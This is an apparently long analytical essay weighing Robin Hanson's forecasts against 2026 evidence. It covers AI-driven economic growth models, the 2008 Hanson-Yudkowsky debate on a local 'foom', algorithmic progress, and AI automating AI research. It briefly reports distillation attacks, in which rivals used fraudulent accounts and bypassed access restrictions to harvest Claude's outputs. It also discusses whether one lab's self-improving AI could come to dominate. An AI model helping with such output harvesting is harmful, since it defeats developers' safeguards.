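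Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of such attacks on Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect outputs. Fortune (2026) reports that theft is difficult to distinguish from standard industry practice.

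Distilling a model is closer to hiring an em under a false name and having an apprentice watch it work. The apprentice learns many of the em's skills but doesn't become a copy of it, and still needs a capable mind of its own. Similarly, a rival that distills a model must still build and train its own. Stealing a model's weights is closer to kidnapping an em, because the thief can run the original at once.

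Hanson was right that the owners of valuable minds would worry about losing their investment in training. His forecasts about torture and slavery have no clear counterpart, since they depend on the stolen mind being able to suffer, and those who fear theft today are companies rather than the models they sell. The protections he imagined would do little against distillation, because a developer must show its model's answers to paying customers. In September 2026, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but stopping rivals from buying conversations that other people have had with the model is much harder.

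## Has the economy begun to grow as the emulation models said?

An employer who can copy workers can expand without waiting for anyone to be born, raised and trained. Hanson forecast that an em economy would double every few weeks, based on economic theory and the history of past jumps in growth.

### Why copyable workers speed up growth

If a company doubles its machines but keeps the same staff, some of the machines will stand idle or do less useful work, so output rises but doesn't double. When output is K^0.5 × L^0.5, where K is machines and L is workers, doubling the machines raises output by only 41 percent, and output per machine falls by 29 percent. As a country keeps adding machines, each one produces less, until all investment goes to replacing those that wear out. After that, growth has to come from better technology or more people.

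Copyable workers remove this limit because factories can make the workers too. Let K now stand for all machines, including the computers that run the workers, and let each unit of K produce B units of output a month. The economy invests a share s of its output, and a share d of its machines wears out each month. The stock of machines then grows by sBK − dK a month, and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

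g = sB − d

Twice as many machines and workers produce twice as much, so B stays constant and output also grows at the rate g. Output doubles every 0.69/g months (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

If machines produce output worth their own cost each month and the economy reinvests half of it, output grows at a continuous rate of 50 percent a month before wear and doubles in about 1.4 months. If 5 percent of the machines wear out each month, doubling takes about 1.5 months. Hanson used similar reasoning about factories in his forecast for ems.

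The result depends heavily on B. Suppose an AI chip, with its share of the data centre, costs $40,000 and rents for $2 an hour. It earns about $17,500 a year, so B is 0.44 a year. If half of those earnings buy new chips and a fifth of the chips wear out each year, the stock grows by only 2 percent a year. Copyable workers can produce fast growth only if they quickly earn back the cost of their hardware.

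### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson built a more cautious model, which covers any machine that can do a person's job:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. L is labour, the sum of human and machine workers. At first a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one. Once computers are cheap enough, investors start building them, and the supply of labour no longer depends on the human population.

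Write a for the yearly growth of technology, h for that of the population, and c for the rate at which computer prices fall. The steady growth rates are:

- Before machines replace labour: g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)
- Afterwards: g = (a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology grows by 1 percent a year and population by 1.5 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years, so c is about 0.35. With these values, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before machines replace labour and by 45 percent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. He considered these values conservative. Raising all three exponents by a fifth, while keeping the earlier growth rate about the same, cuts the doubling time to under six months.

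In this model machines don't wear out, but doubling every input less than doubles output, so accumulating machines can't sustain fast growth unless computer prices keep falling. If prices stopped falling, c would be zero, and growth after full replacement would be 0.01/0.23, or 4.3 percent, no faster than before. This dependence on falling prices is a serious weakness when chips are scarce and their rents are rising, as in 2026. But better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given task by about a factor of three a year, which has the same effect as cheaper computers.

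Hanson also tried a version of his model in which technology improves with production experience. Lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Because the result is so sensitive to this exponent, it is a reason to take acceleration seriously but a poor guide to how fast acceleration would be.

### Extrapolating from farming and industry

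Hanson's historical argument does not depend on a theory of what causes growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes world output since two million BC as three eras of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In his later talk on the book, Hanson gave doubling times of a quarter of a million years for hunting, a thousand years for farming and fifteen years for industry. By those figures, growth sped up 250-fold with farming and about 67-fold with industry. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks.

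Hanson's early forecasts allowed a wider range. In a mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) wrote that within about 50 years the economy might switch to a doubling time of between one month and four years. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he cited a median projection from the historical data that the economy would switch around 2025 to doubling every one to two years.

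A rough count of doublings shows why that date looked reasonable. Farming societies lasted about ten thousand years, during which the economy doubled about ten times. The industrial economy had been growing at its present pace for about a century by 1998, so by 2025 it had doubled eight or nine times.

But two jumps are very few to extrapolate from. The historical series also relies on population estimates for early output, so errors in prehistoric population become errors in growth. The switch did not happen around 2025, but that was the median date, so the forecast gave about even odds that it would not have happened by then. The 50-year window does not end until 2048.

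### What happens when some tasks resist automation

Both theoretical models can exaggerate growth if people remain essential for some tasks, like the lawyer who still had to advise clients and check the drafts that AI wrote. Economists represent this with a formula that lets them choose how easily one input replaces another:

Y = [pM^r + (1 − p)H^r]^(1/r)

M is now machine labour, H is human labour in the tasks only people can do, and p is the share of tasks that machines do. If r is 1, machines and people are perfect substitutes. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes like the one in Hanson's model, and when r is negative, the scarce input holds back the whole economy. With r at −1 and H at 1, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(p/M + 1 − p). Output then cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however many machines the economy has.

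| Share of tasks machines do | Output with 10 times the machine labour | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Income also shifts towards the bottleneck tasks. If machines do 80 percent of the tasks and there is 100 times as much machine labour, those tasks receive less than 4 percent of all income because their output is so cheap. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and it could make a large technical change look small in national accounts.

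These ceilings are less restrictive than they look. In the 80 percent case, if all the displaced workers moved into the remaining 20 percent of tasks and could do the work, human labour there would rise fivefold and the ceiling would rise from 5 to 25. A ceiling also limits the size of the economy, not how fast it grows before reaching that size. An economy that grew fivefold in ten years would average over 17 percent growth a year.

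Hanson also considered jobs that only humans can do, such as serving customers who value being served by a real person. When he kept the human exponent at 0.05, output doubled every 27 months instead of every 18. But his formula assumes that more machine output can make up for scarce human work, and critics of fast-growth forecasts reject that assumption. Nobody knows the right value of r for an economy where machines do most of the work, because no such economy has existed.

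### What output and investment have done

The United States is the best place to look for early effects because it is building the most data centres and keeps detailed national accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second. By coincidence, Hanson's example uses the same 4.3 percent rate for the economy before machines replace labour.

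One good quarter is weak evidence of a new trend. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports growth of only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The average for the latest four quarters is about 2.2 percent, below the average of 3.1 percent since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

Investment in AI, by contrast, is large. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American output. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the boom, which began in mid-2024, with a continuation of the earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of output, but imports accounted for about one percentage point of that. He estimates that the boom had raised output by a cumulative 0.3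 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

Other estimates of AI's contribution are higher, partly because they cover other periods and kinds of spending. Axios reports a calculation by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending, including software and power infrastructure, added 0.73 percentage points, net of imports, to the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a higher estimate from an investment firm. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI investment and AI-related imports were about equally important to third-quarter growth, so the two roughly cancelled out because the accounts subtract imports.

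Furman's estimate is the most useful of these because he compares the economy with what it would have been without the boom, and allows for higher interest rates discouraging other investment. Imports matter less for Hanson's forecast because it covers the whole world, and chips that America imports count as another country's output. But even the full $840 billion is less than 1 percent of world output.

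All these estimates measure spending on building AI. A country could get the same short-run boost by spending as much on something useless. The growth Hanson forecast comes from what the machines produce once they are built, so productivity is the better test.

### What productivity has done

American output per hour worked has grown faster recently than in the 2010s.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Source |
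|---|---|---|
| 2010s | About 1.5% | Syverson |
| Current business cycle, to the end of 2025 | 2.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 3.6% | Newsroom America |

Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, notes that productivity grew roughly half as fast in the 2010s as in the boom from 1995 to 2004, so the recent rise isn't a record for the past forty years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its figure for the business cycle up from 2.0 percent. Its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows slower growth over the latest year than the quarterly rate in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3 percent in that quarter.

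AI probably explains little of the recent rise in U.S. productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far, and they attribute the rise mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the national change. The gains were also concentrated, with the weakest contributors, which make up about 64 percent of the economy, together adding roughly nothing.

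Many firms have adopted AI without changing much. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives reported larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand, rather than from the lower costs that machines replacing labour should bring.

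Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth are far below Hanson's 45 percent. BMO Economics reports that the US Congressional Budget Office assumes generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Anthropic, which has an interest in a high figure, estimated in early 2026 that AI could add 1.0 to 1.2 points a year to labour productivity.

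### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the most careful survey of opinion on this question. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its organisers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. They paid the respondents, who spent eight hours on the survey on average.

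The survey's scenarios assume slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person, though employers might still be slow to adopt it. The table gives median forecasts of average yearly growth in the United States, both with no scenario assumed and with the rapid scenario assumed.

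| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

At 5.3 percent a year, the highest figure in the table, output doubles in about 13 years. The typical AI expert expects machines that surpass people at most tasks to produce growth like that of an ordinary economic boom. Respondents were much less sure about growth in the rapid scenario than about their unconditional forecasts. For the late 2040s, the AI experts' median low and high estimates were 2.3 and 9.3 percent, and some experts gave figures above 10 percent.

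The survey's organisers also found that experts disagree more about how capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Disagreement about bottlenecks and adoption would explain this. Respondents who expected growth to stay near its historical rate cited both, along with ageing populations and past experience with new technology.

The medians are better evidence that economists reject Hanson's conclusion than that he is wrong. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, although its organisers adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent. Forecasters who start from past growth rates will also tend to miss a change of era, as a forecaster in 1700 who used the previous thousand years would have missed the industrial revolution.

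### Does slow growth count against the model?

Hanson's model predicts a boom only once machines replace most labour, so slow growth in 2026 is little evidence for or against it. The small effects on jobs and pay suggest that machines haven't replaced most labour yet.

However, his formula implies that growth should speed up well before machines do everything. The table shows the steady growth rate as more of the combined exponent for labour and ordinary computers, 0.27, shifts from people to machines and his other numbers stay the same. It leaves out the effects of the transition itself, which Hanson found would slow growth early on and add to it later.

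| Share of this work done by machines | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Hanson's starting point) | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 25% | 8.4% | 8 years |
| 50% | 16% | 4.3 years |
| 75% | 27% | 2.5 years |
| 100% | 45% | 1.5 years |

Growth of about 2 percent therefore suggests either that machines still do a small share of the work or that bottlenecks are stronger than Hanson assumed. To tell these apart, economists need to measure the share directly. They should take the tasks that people were paid to do in a fixed year, such as 2020, and count how many are now done by machines. Income would understate the share, because a Baumol effect would shrink the portion that goes to automated tasks. Measures of ability such as METR's time horizons can't replace the count either, since an employer may not use a model that could do the job.

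If machines were doing half of those tasks and growth had stayed below 5 percent for several years, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's model. If world growth instead passed 8 percent for two years while machines did about a quarter of the tasks, that would be good evidence for the model, unless the growth was a recovery from a recession. American growth of 4 or 5 percent would not be enough, because the country has often grown that fast without machine workers.

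Once automation gets going, we could soon know whether the models were right. In one of Hanson's examples, people are three times better suited to a job near the hard end of the scale than to one near the easy end. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years.

The time hardware takes to earn back its cost could give an earlier signal. At the prices in the chip example, a chip takes more than two years, while an economy that doubles in weeks needs machines that do so in about a month. A payback time of a few months would be evidence for Hanson's forecast only if it lasted while factories could make more chips, because a chip shortage could also shorten the payback time.

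## Who predicted better in the 2008 debate on a local or distributed intelligence explosion?

Hanson's growth models describe a whole economy speeding up together. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that improved itself so quickly that nobody else could keep up. They argued about this on Hanson's blog in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's page on the debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for the sudden rise he expected.

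### Two pictures of an intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours. In his scenario, an AI becomes good enough at programming to improve its own design. The new version is a better programmer, so it finds the next improvement sooner, and the gains compound. Yudkowsky expected those gains to stay inside the project because every AI team in 2008 had its own design, and a trick that helped one program was hard to transfer to another. So a small team with a "brain in a box in a basement" might overtake the rest of the world.

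Hanson also expected very fast growth once machines could do people's work, but he thought innovation was too spread out for one team to capture. He wrote that most tools need "lots more than a few key insights", and that they also need thousands of small ones, which build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. He accepted that a few insights are large, but suggested that most are small and that their sizes follow something like a power law.

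Suppose one big idea makes an AI twice as good, and a thousand small ideas each make it 1 percent better. Together, the small ideas multiply its ability by about 21,000 (1.01^1000). A team that keeps the big idea to itself still needs the small ones, and if rivals hold most of them, it will do better by trading ideas than by working in secret. For Yudkowsky to be right about a local explosion, either a few ideas must account for most of the improvement, or an AI must be able to find the small ones quickly by itself.

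### The scoring in 2023

The LessWrong user who reviewed the debate in 2023 thought Hanson's predictions had held up slightly better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. One reader gave Yudkowsky the "obvious advantage" on short timelines and general-purpose designs, and gave Hanson the same advantage on computing power and huge investments. Another thought the reviewer had read Hanson too kindly, arguing that Hanson's views in 2008 implied that deep learning shouldn't work at all.

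Yudkowsky had already said that, on a line from Hanson's position to his own, reality had landed "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer". Simple networks had generalised more widely, and improved faster with more computing power, than he had argued in the debate. But he also admitted he was surprised that AI had become far more capable without the self-improvement he had thought necessary, which doesn't help his original case.

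### Hand-coded knowledge

Cyc combines a database of hand-entered facts, such as "Bob works as an engineer", with software that draws conclusions from them. Its owner says it now has about 25 million entries. Hanson believed AI learned slowly mainly because it knew so little. He thought Cyc's knowledge base was already spectacular, and expected serious AI projects to import it if knowledge mattered that much.

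Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, because its moves don't depend on the words. He thought Cyc would be left with some logic and perhaps the number four, and called the rest "bogus."

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Language models learn their facts from ordinary text and don't need it. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have the wrong content or format. His more general belief, that an AI needs to know a great deal, has held up much better than his example of Cyc.

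Yudkowsky was also right that AI would arrive before brain emulations, but this counts for little because Hanson favoured emulation only modestly in 2008.

### One design for many jobs

Yudkowsky argued in the debate that a machine could hardly match people at something like biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs. Hanson has long seen intelligence as a large collection of separate tools.

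By 2026, a single type of network, the transformer, underlies models that write software, describe pictures and prove theorems. This clearly favors Yudkowsky, though he has claimed too much credit for it. He later recalled telling Hanson that the brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", to suggest that a general design could handle unfamiliar tasks. The LessWrong reviewer searched the whole debate for this argument and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky did predict generality, but it's hard to find a passage where he says a *simple* design would achieve it.

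### Can AI projects share what they learn?

Yudkowsky wrote that if two AIs each form their own concept of an apple and build further ideas on it, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". He expected this to get worse as AIs became more sophisticated. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then settle on one, as cars did, which makes sharing easier.

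AI designs did settle on the transformer. Engineers can now attach an image network to a language model with modest effort, and can sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. The reviewer called this a clear win for Hanson. Some readers objected that averaging works only between models that share a starting point and early training. They also said that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, which would be odd if sharing were as easy as Hanson thought.

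The distillation cases have weakened that objection. Rivals that trained on Claude's answers acquired some of its learned skills without seeing its weights. Yudkowsky was partly right that the internal form of the knowledge is hard to trade. But text turned out to be a good enough way to transfer skills, and how the skills got out matters little to whether one project can keep its lead.

Yudkowsky made a similar prediction about improvements to the AI's design. If projects stayed as incompatible as they were in 2008, he wrote, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put". Projects have since become more compatible, and a better way to train transformers can help every company that uses them. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in an online discussion of AI progress, lists methods that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot have published. DeepSeek,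 for instance, divides parts of its network into 256 small "experts" and sends each token to only eight of them, and any competitor can read the description and copy the method.

Hanson still had the better forecast, although Western companies publish less and some improvements probably stay within the company that made them for a while. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also says Anthropic can't see its rivals' training data, so this is only a guess.

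### How much is human knowledge worth?

Hanson thought that if a few people were given better brains and left in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has much more accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the design of the brain. He pointed out that other animals had been around for millions of years longer than people, and that the extra time hadn't helped them.

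In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became better than programs trained on them. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his side, because the program hadn't needed centuries of human expertise. Hanson thought it was very slight evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to do well without much knowledge. Go has fixed rules, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs.

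The most general AI systems, however, are language models, which developers train on a large share of everything people have written. Nobody has built a comparable system without that text. Even the models that went beyond human mathematics in 2026 had first learned from it. Hanson was therefore right about what it took to build general AI, but this supports him less than it seemed to in 2023, because he also expected the need for human knowledge to keep slowing progress.

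### A few insights or thousands?

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of 2008 from human level, and that only one or two of them might be really important. The reviewer preferred Hanson's estimate of thousands, and cited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had said GPT-4 improved on its predecessor in a hundred little ways. A commenter answered that the first system to reach any level tends to be full of hacks, which later versions can do without.

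The dispute continues among people who study language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a few changes made a very large difference. One was the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Another, in 2022, corrected a mistaken rule for dividing computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more text. Many of his claims rest on a paper by Gundlach and colleagues. According to the reply that lists DeepSeek's methods, that paper tested only six smaller changes and left out dozens that leading models use.

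Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is closer to Hanson's view. It describes most progress as incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Its examples of exceptions, which come years apart, are the transformer and "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token to a few parts of the network.

Both sides can be right, because many small gains can multiply to about as much as one large gain. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 91. Twenty small improvements of 25 percent each would cut it by a factor of 87 (1.25^20). I expect histories of AI to mention the transformer and leave out the small improvements, though developers need both.

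### Computing power or algorithms?

Yudkowsky thought a mind about as smart as a person could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996. He expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" in an intelligence explosion. Hanson thought AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

In 2023 the reviewer scored this as one of Hanson's best predictions. The deep learning boom began in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger image network. From then until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. A 2008 desktop that did 50 billion operations a second would need about 60 million years to perform 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold for the largest models. Running a model takes far less computation, but only after it has been trained.

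One reader answered by imagining what researchers in 2008 could have done with modern chips or with the paper that describes the transformer. The chips might have helped them invent the transformer a little sooner, while the paper might have let them get a long way on the hardware they had.

The evidence from 2026 is more favorable to Yudkowsky. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post on how companies might agree to limit their pace, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that the company had kept secret. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever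 exceeding that figure in a single run. A commenter on backslashN's *Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Kaplan's comparison of older models shows what better training methods can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o only 127. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning after the text prediction stage. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the algorithm.

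AI research can be expensive even when training runs are cheap. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. By Sacra's ratio, Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That money also pays for serving customers, testing ideas and producing training data. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. A project in a basement couldn't afford that much, which supports Hanson's position even if algorithms produced most of the gains.

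### Gains that depend on scale

Researchers usually measure an algorithm by the computing power it saves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

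The saving can depend on how much computing power the developer has. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, switching from the LSTM to the transformer was equivalent to having 6 times as much computing power at about 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much at 10^17. The 91-fold figure is an extrapolation to the scale of 2017.

This makes it hard to divide the credit between algorithms and hardware. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM with 10^15 operations to a transformer with 10^17. The result is as good as an LSTM with 2,800 times the original computing power. If the algorithm changes first, it accounts for a factor of 6 and the extra hardware for the remaining 467. If the hardware changes first, it accounts for a factor of 100 and the algorithm for 28. The final model is the same either way, so whether "algorithms dominated" depends partly on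 which change is counted first.

It also affects whether AI could improve explosively without more chips. Such an explosion would fit Yudkowsky's picture, because a project that needs more hardware has to buy it from the rest of the economy. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1 once AI does the research, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If r is below 1, progress fizzles out because new ideas become too hard to find.

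Past data make r look too high, because hardware was growing at the same time. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so the gain seems to be 3.3-fold. But at the 2025 scale, the new algorithms give only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson considers this bias small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months. Yet correcting for it in this example lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, which would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. Unless the estimate of r is comfortably above 1, even a small bias could mean the true value is below 1, and companies haven't published the data needed to check.

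### Has any lab pulled away?

Public data show a close race among language model developers, whereas one developer's lead should be growing if Yudkowsky's picture applied to these models. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 150 to 162.5 between August 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each held the top score at some point in that period, and no new record beat the last by much more than 3 points. The best open models are some months behind, though Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test a month after Opus came out.

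Companies also have better models that they haven't released. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from November scores 186.3 on the company's own index, while Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model, scores 179.4. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points between June and November, so at that pace the internal model is about three and a half months ahead. OpenAI also has a stronger internal model, but Anthropic doesn't know its score. Outsiders can't tell which company is ahead, or by how much.

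Followers catch up partly because it takes less computing power each year to match an old result. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the amount falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, produce most of this effect. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach the leader's present level in about fifteen months at Epoch's sixfold rate, ten months at 16-fold and under seven at 60-fold. All three times are far longer than the weeks or hours in Yudkowsky's scenario, so this kind of catch-up helps the follower only while the leader moves slowly.

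### AI that does AI research

Yudkowsky's mechanism has begun to operate in the sense that AI now helps build better AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way to track this. By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that "leading" means doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its records and had Claude models rate them, so the 26 percent depends on Claude's judgement of its own role.

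*When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model has to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap, while two researchers closed 23 percent in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

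METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled implies a much larger speedup for its researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup at about ten times. Algorithms are only part of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because good ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

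Others get very different numbers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speedup needed to double progress at about five times, and quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that implies roughly forty. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, whereas METR attributed 80 percent to it. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both rise fourfold, progress is four times as fast, but a fourfold rise in labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic expanded its research computing in step with its AI labour. This would make commercial sense, but he infers it from the company's incentives.

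This evidence doesn't yet show whether Hanson or Yudkowsky predicted better, because several companies are automating their research at once. Suppose two labs each advance one step a month, and one is three steps ahead. The leader then reaches a level where AI doubles its speed. The follower reaches that level three months later and also speeds up, but the leader is now six steps ahead. The leader is still three months ahead, but each further doubling of both labs' speed also doubles its lead in steps. The gap in time could therefore stay constant, as Hanson might expect, while the gap in ability becomes large enough for one lab to dominate, as Yudkowsky feared.

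The answer depends on how far AI research can speed up before it runs short of chips, experiments or ideas. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. A doubling over a year at a company that spends billions is much slower than foom, but the early part of an explosion might look the same.

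### Byrnes's case that the basement is still to come

Byrnes accepts that language models have developed gradually and in public, but thinks we can infer little from this about what comes next. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models use the wrong kind of algorithm to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in essentially every field. He cites the human brain as evidence that a better kind exists. A small genome specifies it, and people with the same brain design learned to farm, do science and build rockets. He thinks researchers will eventually find the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" behind these abilities.

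He expects the rest to happen quickly. Training such a system might take a single gaming graphics card. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas the AI 2027 scenario assumes millions. He expects this step to take at most two years of calendar time, and perhaps less than a week.

Byrnes expects such a short gap because of how he thinks the new system would learn. A language model becomes useful early by imitating human text, but a system that doesn't imitate has to work everything out for itself, so it will look unimpressive until it is nearly as able as a person. The same way of learning should then keep improving it, much as game-playing programs that learn from scratch pass the best humans soon after reaching a good human standard. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes thinks this would be sudden even if the AI didn't improve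 itself.

A common objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes answers that valuable ideas can stay hidden for a long time, and gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. That weakens his prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library, though it doesn't refute his point about hidden ideas. If language models can help find the new algorithm, the companies that own the most of them have a better chance of finding it than a small team in a basement.

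Byrnes's low estimates also give a reason to expect a distributed explosion, because a system that one graphics card can train is easy to copy. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to build one once the method is known. The explosion would stay local only if the discoverers kept their secret and finished before anyone else caught up. They might manage that if finishing took weeks, but it would be much harder if it took two years.

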